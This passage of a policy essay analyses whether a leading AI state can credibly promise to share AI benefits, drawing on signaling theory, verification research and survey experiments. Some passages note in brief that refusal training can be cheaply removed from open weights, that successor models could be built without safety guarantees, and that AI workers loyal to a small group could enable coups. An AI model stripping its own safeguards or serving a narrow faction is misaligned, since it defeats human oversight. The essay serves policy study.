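Poor detection also means that the penalty has to be larger. Suppose a leader that withholds 30 has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. It would lose only 6 on average from a penalty of 30, so the penalty has to be at least 150 to deter it. But false alarms limit how large the penalty can be, as they do for a deposit. If the test also wrongly flagged an honest leader 10% of the time, that leader would lose 15 on average from a penalty of 150, more than the 10 it would lose from resistance. Repeated tests would help if their errors were independent.

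When the promise is to help poorer countries, the rival may also have to rely on what the recipients report. Those governments may not want to complain about problems with a delivery if they depend on the leading state for more.

### A share of an unknown total

A rival can easily check whether the leader has paid a fixed sum, but to check a percentage it also has to know the leader's total gains. Suppose a leader has promised a tenth of its gains from AI, which come to 1,000. If it reports 600, it will pay 60 and keep 40 that it owes. An honest leader that had gained 600 would also pay 60, so the rival cannot tell from the payment whether the leader has underreported.

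The leader and its companies hold most of the evidence about the total benefit from AI. Listed companies publish audited accounts. Sales are a better basis for a promise than profits, because a company can lower its profits by counting more costs. But sales leave out much of what AI is worth. A company that uses its best model for its own research may sell nothing, and a government that uses AI in its ministries has no sales.

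If a leader promised access to its best model, outsiders might not know that the model existed. This problem is already visible in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which made its capability public, but a company that wanted to hide such a model could keep its results secret.

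Some companies have begun to disclose more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories. The company has published figures on how it divides its computing power, and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), also released figures on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to compress text. OpenAI had published its own figures a month earlier. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in value.

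A promise to share computing power might be easier to check than a promise to share income. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every use of their chips, publish a breakdown as often as every two weeks and let an outside auditor check it. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same logs could show how much computing power a company provides to recipients. Dean and Larsen think that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If a company had promised a tenth of its computing power, an error equal to 6% of the total would be more than half of the promised share.

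Dishonest executives could still mislead the auditors, or a company could use chips that do not appear in the logs. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, checking only broad totals, such as how much compute goes to training models and how much to running them, will probably not be enough.

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly concerned limits on AI rather than promises to share its benefits. Harack and colleagues observe that linking a payment to companies' financial results would require checking financial data, but they do not examine how to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves benefit sharing outside its scope. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues include benefit sharing among the purposes that verifiable rules could serve. But their methods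 check models, data and code, so they could be more useful for verifying a promise of access than a promise of money.

### Why it is hard to prove that nothing is hidden

Patell and Guest, drawing on Baker and colleagues, say that if a leader promises restraint, a rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows about lack either the ability or the tendency to threaten other states, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. If the leader promises to share, the rival would need to believe that it is receiving what was promised, and that the leader is not hiding a better model or income that it ought to share.

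Harack and colleagues explain that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. If a state promises to share all its research on a subject, the recipient can test the findings it receives but may never know whether other work took place in secret. To find out, the recipient would need evidence covering every place where such work could happen, or several kinds of evidence that the state would struggle to fake together.

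Counting chips is a partial solution, because computing power is finite. If a leader owns a million AI chips and inspectors can account for the use of 900,000, hidden projects can use at most 100,000, unless the leader makes chips in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to find the chips, including supply-chain records, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

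How much the missing tenth matters depends on what the leader has promised. If it has promised not to attack, the missing tenth would be alarming, because one secret system might be enough for an attack. If it has promised a percentage of its AI income, and income is roughly proportional to chips, the recipients would lose about a tenth of their share. If it has promised access to its best model, it could break the promise with a single secret training run.

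Chip counts are also an imperfect guide to how good a model is. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that AI laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. A rival that relied on chip counts could therefore miss a strong model that needed relatively few chips.

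Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of check, which could back one another up. Inspectors could use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. They could also use whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Governments could start using these human sources with little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A determined state could probably evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

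A sincere leader may still refuse inspections, because they can reveal more than the rival needs to know. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers could use what the inspectors learned to attack his regime. A leading AI state would worry that a rival's inspectors might steal the knowledge the rival needed to catch up. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make commitments credible without exposing such secrets. With confidential computing, for example, the leader's model and the rival's tests can run on the same machine without either side seeing the other's data.

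### Six pledges compared

The table applies the three questions to pledges that a leading AI state might make.

| Pledge | Can the rival see the act? | Can it see what the act costs the leader? | Can it see the penalty for breaking the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build power stations abroad and give them away (sunk cost) | Yes | Partly: the leader may profit from the data centres they supply | The gift creates no penalty |
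| Sell AI chips abroad below cost (sunk cost) | Yes: recipients can count the chips | Poorly: the discount may be a way to win customers | The sale creates no penalty |
| Pass a law that pays out 5% of AI revenue each year (tied hands) | Yes | Only if it knows the revenue | Partly: the leader could understate revenue or repeal the law |
| Sign a treaty to pay a fixed sum each year (tied hands) | Yes | Yes | Partly: a missed payment is obvious, but other states' will to punish it is not |
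| Publicly promise access to the leader's best model (tied hands) | Partly: it can see the promise and use a model, but cannot tell whether the model is the best | Poorly | Poorly: outsiders may never notice a breach |
| Deposit bonds with a neutral bank until the leader has paid a fixed sum (returnable deposit) | Yes | Mostly: the bonds have a market price | Mostly: the bank can confirm that it holds them, but not that it would dare to keep them |

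Sunk costs and deposits are the easiest acts for a rival to see, because the leader hands something over before the rival has to decide. The rival can judge the cost of a bond deposit more easily than that of construction or cheap exports, since the leader has few commercial reasons to leave bonds in a foreign bank. The cost of a treaty to pay a fixed sum is also easy to judge, though the rival will see the leader bear it only later. Deposits have the most visible penalty for breaking the promise, though sunk costs have none.

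What the leader promises matters as much as the type of signal. Even a deposit cannot secure a promise of access to the leader's best model if nobody notices that the leader has kept a better one. The leader could promise a percentage of something outsiders can count, such as the audited sales of named companies or the chips that leave its factories, as a compromise between a fixed sum and a percentage of all its gains.

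## What still binds a leader that no longer needs partners

A penalty that a rival can see today may be gone by the time the leader wants to stop sharing. Foreign governments can punish a leading AI state only while it needs their trade, supplies or goodwill, and a large enough lead could leave it needing very little. The rival has to decide now whether to accept the leader's rise, because it may be unable to resist later. This timing can cause a conflict both sides would prefer to avoid.

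### Why a rival may resist even when nothing is hidden

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) studies two sides that divide a stream of income. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can fight, which settles the division for good but destroys part of the income. The balance of power is shifting, so one side will soon be able to get more by fighting than it can now. Both sides know all this, including exactly what the other wants.

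Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing AI income worth 1 a year forever. Both value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A war would destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 8. Each side has an even chance of winning now, so each expects 4 from a war. By next year, the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90%.

To keep the peace, the leader has to offer the rival at least 4. It can hand over all of this year's income, which is worth 1. But next year the leader could get 7.2 from a war (90% of 8), so the rival won't believe any promise that leaves the leader with less than that. The rival can therefore count on at most 2.8 from next year onwards, which is worth 2.52 today. The leader's best credible offer comes to 3.52, so the rival does better by fighting at once.

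Both sides end up worse off than if they had split the benefits evenly without a war, which would have given each of them 5. Powell compares such failures to a contract dispute, where arbitration would save both parties the cost of a lawsuit, but only if the loser cannot ignore the result.

In general, bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than peace would save. Here the value of war to the leader rises by 2.48 in today's terms (90% of 7.2, minus 4), while peace would save only 2. A slower shift of the same size can make a bargain possible. If the leader's chance of winning took two years to reach 90%, passing 80% after the first, the leader could hand over both years' income and credibly promise 2.8 after that. The rival would accept this offer, which is worth about 4.17 to it today.

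A leader can break a sharing promise without a war, simply by withholding benefits. But the same limit applies, because once the leader is dominant it will share only as much as the rival could still make it lose. In the example, the leader would give up 2.8 to avoid a war because it would lose that much by fighting. A leader that could ignore the rival without losing anything would have no such reason to share. The leader also can't solve the problem by paying early if most of the income from AI will come later.

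More information may not help either. Powell notes that in 1939 Britain grew more confident that it faced a government it would rather fight than satisfy. Similarly, a rival that became certain that a leader planned to keep everything would have more reason to resist.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation of war is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If sabotage delayed an AI leader by only a year, the rival would face the same shift in power a year later, so resistance would be worth less than in the example unless the rival could use the extra year to catch up.

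### What remains of each signal

A gift already made is a sunk cost, so it does not constrain a dominant leader unless it made the recipient strong enough to retaliate. The gift is still evidence of what the government wanted at the time, but this evidence becomes less useful as the officials responsible leave office.

Foreign penalties hurt the leader less as it becomes more independent. Patell and Guest observe that states usually hold each other accountable because they expect future dealings. A dominant state might care much less about them. Today a trade embargo could cut the United States off from Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. If AI helped the country build replacements at home, the main harm from an embargo would be the loss of foreign customers.

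Patell and Guest expect the leader to still care somewhat about its reputation, because a state may prefer being rich and admired to ruling others as a tyrant. Breaking a promise to share would probably hurt its reputation less than tyranny would, because the leader can stop sharing without ruling anybody and may still look generous compared with a conqueror.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Karl Mueller argues that a state's vulnerability to punishment reassures its rivals only if they believe they could punish it severely enough to deter it. He also finds that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. In a sharing promise, such rewards give the leader more control than the recipient, because the leader can withhold benefits from a recipient that misbehaves,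 while a recipient that depends on those benefits has little means of punishing the leader.

Domestic penalties may last longer than foreign ones, because a lead over other countries does not by itself free a government from its own courts, legislature and voters. A president who can ignore foreign sanctions can still lose an election. Judges, legislators and voters may not care much about a promise to foreigners, but their power over the government does not depend on its need for trade.

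AI could also weaken the domestic checks on a leading state's government. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon cites research on coups in which politicians, generals or AI executives use AI workers that are loyal only to them, and perhaps robot armies. A government with such a workforce would depend less on officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders. If it also raised most of its revenue from AI companies, it would depend less on ordinary taxpayers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) counts damage to liberal democracy among the main risks of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, warns that a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. In that case, a domestic law guaranteeing payments to other countries would bind the leading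 state no better than a treaty.

A deposit held abroad does not depend on voters or on the leader's need for allies. It remains useful if the holder can keep it safe and its value keeps pace with the leader's wealth.

### How a penalty fades

Suppose a leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise but face a penalty of 150. Its growing independence reduces the penalty by 10% each period, while growing AI revenue raises the gain by 10%.

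| Period | Penalty | Gain from breaking the promise | Insincere leader's net result if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | −50 |
| 1 | 135 | 110 | −25 |
| 2 | 121.5 | 121 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 109.35 | 133.1 | +23.75 |

The promise still binds in period 2, but only barely, and it fails in period 3. Today the penalty for defaulting is 50% larger than the temptation, but a rival that looked ahead would expect an insincere leader to default eventually, perhaps when resistance was no longer possible.

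The fading penalty still helps because it postpones the loss. If the rival values each period at 90% of the one before, losing 50 in period 3 is equivalent to losing about 36 now. The rival would then accept the lead if the chance that the leader is insincere were at most 27%, compared with 20% without the penalty.

A larger starting penalty would bind the leader only slightly longer. A starting penalty of 300 would bind it only through period 5. To last through period 10, the penalty would have to start at about 744.

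Promising a fixed total of 100, paid 10 at a time, may work better. The amount the leader could still withhold would always be less than the fading penalty, so even an insincere leader would finish paying. The rival would get no share of later growth, but it might prefer a smaller sum it expects to receive over a percentage it does not expect the leader to pay.

The penalty may also vanish suddenly. If a breakthrough let the leader make its own advanced chips, foreign suppliers could quickly lose most of their influence. The rival would be in less danger if it could still resist in period 3, because it could accept the lead now and act when the penalty failed. It should therefore compare how long the penalty will last with how long it will be able to resist.

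### When intentions change

To model a change of intentions, Patell and Guest suppose that a sincere leader turns insincere with probability p before it becomes dominant. The rival can apply the same test it used for its initial doubts, so it accepts the lead only if p is at most c/L, or 20%.

A penalty above G would bind the changed government too, so the 20% limit matters most for sunk costs and for penalties that have faded.

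Even a small annual risk of insincerity soon reaches the limit of what a rival can tolerate. If a sincere leader has a 5% chance of turning insincere each year, the chance that it has turned is 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five. A rival that already sees a 10% chance that the leader is insincere can tolerate only about an 11% chance that a sincere leader will become insincere.

A country can tolerate more risk when relying on a promise to share than on a promise not to attack. If resistance still cost 10, a country that might lose its independence could set L at 1,000 and would tolerate only a 1% risk, though resistance would probably cost more than 10 if it meant war. A country that would lose only some income might set L at 20 and tolerate a 50% risk.

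Patell and Guest suspect that rivals will expect the leading state's intentions to worsen as it nears dominance, because no official has ever held so much power. Its willingness to share benefits could rise or fall. A richer government may find a fixed payment easier to afford, or it may start to see the payment as charity that it can withdraw.

According to Patell and Guest, appointing officials with a record of restraint could help a little, and regular diplomacy could provide fresh evidence of a government's aims. A leader that promises to share could similarly appoint people who have run international programmes. But a later president can dismiss them, and a government that doesn't intend to share can give diplomatic assurances almost as easily as one that does.

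### Removing the option to cheat

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for a leader to break its promise. To back a promise not to attack, the leader might build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. Such a guarantee would still bind the leader after it stopped needing partners and after its intentions changed.

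Sharing is harder to guarantee this way, because the AI has to deliver something as well as refuse harmful requests. A leader could publish a model's weights, so that it could no longer withhold the model. It could also put chips under the recipients' control, or train its models to keep serving recipients after a government orders them to stop. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models' specifications, and a leader could add its duty to share to those specifications.

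But developers still cannot make AI models follow such rules reliably. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes the model refuse requests. The leader would have its own models' weights, so it could try to remove the duty to share. Recipients would also struggle to verify that the model they inspected was the one the leader used.

Guarantees about AI models may not cover what the models invent. A model that refuses to design weapons might still help develop technology that soldiers could later use. Similarly, a leader that had promised access to its model could keep that promise but withhold the medicines, materials and machines that its own copies had invented.

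A leader could also build a successor without the guarantee, using help from a model that has it. This is a particular problem for sharing, because access to an old model loses value as better ones appear. Patell and Guest consider requiring each AI system to help build only successors with the same guarantee. They warn that this would be extremely hard to achieve, and that it could prevent developers from correcting an AI system's goals or make a bad set of principles permanent.

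Some guarantees against attack would do little to ensure that the leader keeps sharing. Patell and Guest describe "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that stop their owner from using them for a first strike. If these made up most of the leader's arsenal, a recipient would have less reason to fear that the leader would use force to take back benefits it had already shared, but the leader could still stop delivering new ones.

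### The case against relying on promises

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states cannot trust a rival that alone possesses superintelligence. They expect a state that fully automates AI research to move far ahead of its competitors, even from a lead of only a few months. By their reading, most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. This would be the kind of large, fast shift in power that causes bargaining to fail in Powell's model. A penalty that seemed heavy when the leader made its promise might lose most of its force before the first large payment was due.

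Hendrycks and Khoja show much more convincingly that such a shift would be dangerous than that assurances must fail. Their example is that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful intentions. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust by showing restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja also write about threats to survival, whereas a rival that fears only poverty might accept some risk that the leader will break its promise.

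One proposal is for states to deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects that endanger them. The threats would escalate if a project continued, and inspections could later reduce the need for sabotage. AI projects are vulnerable at present because they need huge data centres and rely on fragile supply chains. This could support a sharing promise, since a leader whose projects can still be sabotaged has a reason to keep its rivals satisfied. But critics doubt that the threat would stop a determined state, because halting a project could be as bad for it as losing the project to sabotage.

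A leader also has reasons to reduce its vulnerability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. This would make it harder for a rival to stop the leader, but also harder for the rival to enforce its share of the benefits. Mueller writes in his RAND chapter that a state cannot maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures others.

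*AI 2040* describes a more ambitious alternative, Plan A, under which other countries would catch up instead of relying on the leader's promises. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lists distributing AI's benefits among the plan's aims.

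Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought describes a version in which the United States moves nearly all its data centres to Mongolia, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls the deal "trustless" because neither side could defect even if it wanted to. In *Introducing Plan A*, the planners estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips.

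This would share power as well as benefits. Countries with their own frontier companies would no longer depend on the leader's generosity, though countries without them might still depend on someone else's. Forethought also warns of "dry tinder", the risk that a collapse of the deal would set off much faster AI progress than would otherwise have happened. In Powell's terms, breaking the deal could then cause an even larger and faster shift in power.

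*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that Plan A gives the two governments no agreed procedure for settling ordinary disputes about what to prohibit before either side resorts to destroying computers. A country that relied less on AI chips might start the destruction to gain an advantage. China might not want the deal if it doubts that it will fall behind. One of the plan's authors replies that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the side ahead. This is also a difficulty, because the leader would have to agree while it had less reason to.

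Other proposals would avoid creating a dominant state. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight. Several states would then own the benefits from the start, so no leader would have to hand them over later. These plans also depend on promises, but the leader would have to keep them while its rivals could still punish a breach.

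### How much reassurance an uncertain rival needs

The case against promises is strongest when a rival is certain that the leader will become dominant. Patell and Guest think real governments will probably be less sure, and will therefore need less reassurance. The credibility of a promise to share depends on whether the leader could do without its partners.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is insincere, and it will resist if the chance of being cheated exceeds 20%. If the rival is certain that the leader will become independent, the chance of being cheated is 30%, so it resists. If it thinks independence is only 60% likely, the chance falls to 18%, and it accepts.

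This calculation treats the two doubts as separate, but they may be connected, because a government that works hard to become independent may also be less willing to share. If independence were 60% likely and half of the leaders that achieved it would then cheat, the risk of cheating would be 30%.

A rival may also believe that the leader's dominance will be short. Suppose it expects to lose only three years of a ten-year share before it catches up or finds other suppliers. If its loss falls in proportion, from 50 to 15, it can accept a 67% risk of that loss. The leader would also have more reason to protect its reputation if it expected to need other states again.

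Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the RAND collection, assume that the major powers will reach important AI milestones too close together for any one power to reshape the international order. They cite China's progress despite American export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. How much reassurance a rival needs depends heavily on which forecast it believes.

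Fearon doubts that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that a strike to destroy another country's nuclear weapons would require thousands of uncertain steps to work together, with no realistic way to test the whole operation. Even if missile defences became nearly perfect, a threatened state could smuggle weapons into the leader's cities or hide them at sea. North Korea has only 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. Fearon concludes that getting advanced AI first would give a state only limited power to coerce nuclear-armed countries.

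If Fearon is right, China and Russia have less reason to resist an American lead out of fear for their survival, but his argument does less to make a promise to share benefits believable. Fearon expects nuclear states to resist threats to their vital interests, because the outcome depends partly on which side cares enough to risk escalation. But a threat of nuclear war over a late payment or an outdated AI model would be hard to believe. A nuclear-armed rival might feel safe enough to accept the leader's rise and still doubt that it would receive its share. Countries without nuclear weapons would have neither that safety nor any assurance of a share.

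Rivals may resist even if Fearon is right, because they act on what they believe AI can do. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power AI could bring, especially when its rival feels insecure. But he notes that AI companies influence these beliefs more than the American government does, and they have strong reasons to promise investors extraordinary capabilities.

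## Whether costly signals are believed: experiments and alliance records

In a signaling game, the rival works out which kinds of leader would send a costly signal and adjusts its beliefs accordingly. Real officials may ignore a signal that should convince them, or believe a promise that an insincere leader could make just as easily. Political scientists have looked for evidence in survey experiments, games played for money and the history of alliances. Most of this research concerns threats, so it is weaker evidence about promises to share.

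### Threats backed by each kind of cost

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in an online survey in December 2017. Each participant read about two unnamed countries in a territorial dispute. Country X threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew, and the threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". One group read that X had already paid and could not recover the money (sunk cost). The other groups read that X would pay only if it failed to carry out the threat (tied hands), that it would pay in installments whatever it did (installment cost), or that it had paid and would get the money back by carrying out the threat (reducible cost). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

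| Kind of cost | Rating when the threat costs 0 | Rating when it costs 2 | Rating when it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk or reducible cost clearly made the threat more believable than no cost did. Tying hands had a smaller effect, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3.5% of the time. The effect of installment costs was too small to rule out chance. Quek suggests that people discount costs that come later, which would make it harder for a leader to reassure its rival with twenty years of maintenance payments.

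A cost of 2 helped only when X could recover it. In the other three experiments, the threat that cost 2 scored slightly below the free one, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's argument that a state choosing a small signal reveals it was unwilling to send a larger one.

The experiment is good evidence that a returnable deposit can persuade people, but much weaker evidence that it persuades them better than an equally large penalty. In the table, reducible costs produced the largest rise in ratings, partly because they started from the lowest rating. At a cost of 10, they scored almost the same as tied hands. The wording alone probably moved the ratings by more than a point, because the four versions of the free threat had average ratings from 3.11 to 4.45 even though none of them cost X anything.

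Quek told participants exactly what the threat cost, whereas a rival would have to estimate the cost of a leader's signal. Participants were also bystanders who lost nothing if they judged wrongly. They did not know how much X would gain by breaking its word, so they could not judge whether the cost was large enough to deter X.

### Receivers with something at stake

In earlier experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek had people play signaling games for money, some online and some in a laboratory at MIT. Receivers had to decide whether to give way to a sender's threat. Quek assigned resolve at random, and senders with high resolve were more likely to pay for a sunk-cost signal, as the theory predicts. But receivers did not use this information and gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid. They were also surprisingly ready to believe threats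 that cost nothing: 51% of those who received one online gave way, as did 56% in the laboratory.

The signal in these games cost only 2 on the same ten-point scale. In theory that was enough to separate resolved senders from unresolved ones, but in the later survey a sunk cost of 2 persuaded nobody. Receivers might have responded to a larger payment. A sincere AI leader may therefore find that the smallest payment that works in a model fails in practice. In the earlier example where any payment between 110 and 160 would separate the two types, the leader would do better to pay 150 than 111. If the workable range were only a few points wide, the leader would have no room to overpay.

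Tying hands could fail in the same way if the rival does not notice the penalty. Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which Quek cites, found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Historical accounts of the Cuban missile crisis suggest that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to what President Kennedy would lose at home by backing down.

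Survey evidence is more encouraging. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader who either threatened an American military base and then did nothing, or never made a threat. Participants guessed whether the leader's own people would approve. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Americans can therefore see that a foreign leader loses support at home by backing down.

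Participants expected a dictator to lose about as much approval as an elected leader (30.0 points versus 27.1, a difference that could be due to chance). This suggests that an authoritarian state leading in AI could also make a public promise look binding. But the experiment measured approval, which matters less to a leader who cannot lose office, and it concerned empty threats rather than broken promises to share benefits.

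The officials who would judge a promise to share might reason differently from online volunteers. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected how resolved the legislators thought a state was, and the public responded to both as well. This similarity makes surveys of ordinary people a more useful guide to what officials would think.

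The legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience, explained these differences. A leading AI state could therefore convince one government in a rival state and then have to start again with its successor, even if the promise had not changed.

### Alliances and weapons on allied soil

Alliances offer evidence from real conflicts. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared two ways a nuclear power can show that it would defend another country: signing a public alliance with it or stationing nuclear weapons there. They used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify 23 publicly known foreign deployments up to 2000, then tested whether the host countries were less likely to be attacked.

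In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser find that a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections a country could have. Alliances with nuclear powers deterred attacks much better than ordinary alliances, but stationing the weapons abroad made no detectable difference. They conclude that public commitments, which critics call "scraps of paper", are even more effective than deployments.

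On one interpretation, an alliance ties the signer's hands, because signing it costs little but breaking it in public would damage the signer's reputation. A deployment would then be a sunk cost, because it is expensive and, now that missiles can cross oceans, barely affects how a nuclear war would end. On this reading, tying hands works but sinking costs does not.

Neither label fits perfectly. A nuclear base also has installment costs, which Quek says include the risk of an accident or of losing control of a weapon. Withdrawing the weapons might look like abandoning the ally, so a deployment probably also ties hands to some extent. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe a similar dispute about whether mobilization works mainly by tying hands or by shifting the balance of power.

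Alliances may deter attacks for reasons that have little to do with tied hands. Nuclear powers tend to sign alliances with countries they would want to defend anyway, and Reiter's work on flexible treaty language suggests that the treaties bind them only loosely. Alliances may therefore succeed because the allies share interests that a leading AI state and its rival do not.

The null result for deployments is also doubtful. If nuclear powers sent weapons to the countries in most danger, those countries would have been attacked more often than others even without the weapons, which could hide a real benefit. With only 23 deployments, a moderate effect would also be hard to detect. In a dissertation on American deployments, Sorg finds evidence that the United States used the weapons to reassure allies and to project power, but not that it used them to deter attacks on those allies. If those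 were their purposes, the number of attacks is a poor measure of whether the weapons worked. The allies are the closest counterpart to the countries that would receive AI benefits, and the attack records do not show what they believed.

A promise to defend an ally resembles a promise to share, since both require the stronger state to do something costly later. But an alliance can deter an attack with far less credibility than a promise to share needs. A potential attacker may hold back if it sees even a small chance that a nuclear power will keep its word, because the consequences would be catastrophic. In the running example, by contrast, a rival accepts an AI leader's rise only if it is at least 80% sure that the leader will share.

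### Promises of restraint

People seem to find friendly signals harder to believe than hostile ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that mobilizing a small part of an army was enough to convince people of a state's hostility, but withdrawing even a large part did not convince them of its goodwill. The ratings in Quek's survey may therefore overstate how believable a promise would be, because a cost that makes a threat believable might not do the same for an offer to share.

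Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested a promise of restraint on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. In their scenario, a crisis set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognise the Chinese claim to islands that Japan controls, and threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region if Washington refuses. China's leader adds that he looks forward to peaceful relations. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Each participant also read either that China had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years or that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

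Participants then judged whether China would leave American forces alone if the United States gave way, and whether it would carry out its threat if the United States refused. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means roughly even odds.

| What participants read | Belief in China's promise | Belief in China's threat |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is stronger in the region | 1.99 | 1.78 |
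| China is stronger in the region | 1.81 | 2.18 |
| China broke its agreement with Vietnam | 1.72 | 1.99 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | 2.06 | 1.98 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. A record of restraint strengthened the promise without weakening the threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. This is encouraging for an AI leader that has kept its earlier agreements. But even with a good record, the average participant thought China was about as likely to break its word as to keep it. The rival in the running example tolerates only a 20% risk, so it would resist if it had the same doubts about a promise to share.

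Participants were also more willing to give way when China was stronger, although they trusted it less. China's greater power strengthened its threat more than it weakened its promise. A leading AI state could easily mistake this kind of acceptance for reassurance, when a rival that gives way because resistance looks hopeless may look for a chance to resist later.

Cebul and colleagues found no sign that a good record matters less when a state is stronger. However, the stronger China in their scenario was superior only in its region, and the United States could still fight back. China's record with Vietnam is still relevant to a dominant leader, because China is far stronger than Vietnam and its conduct there was some evidence of how it treats a country that cannot easily punish it. A leading AI state could build a comparable record by sharing with small countries that have nothing to offer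 in return. An insincere leader could do the same, but it would have to keep sharing for years.

The broken agreement with Vietnam involved new Chinese demands, so participants may have reacted to the aggression as much as to the broken promise. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. The buildup was the same in both versions, so any difference in their reactions had to come from the broken commitment.

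Information about a broken commitment lowered Americans' belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by about 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91. Americans thus held a broken commitment against a rival more than against an ally.

That pattern weakens the penalty for breaking a promise to share benefits where it would matter most. A leading AI state depends on its allies for supplies and trade, but they may be the most willing to excuse a broken promise. Its rivals would judge it more harshly but probably have less cooperation to withdraw.

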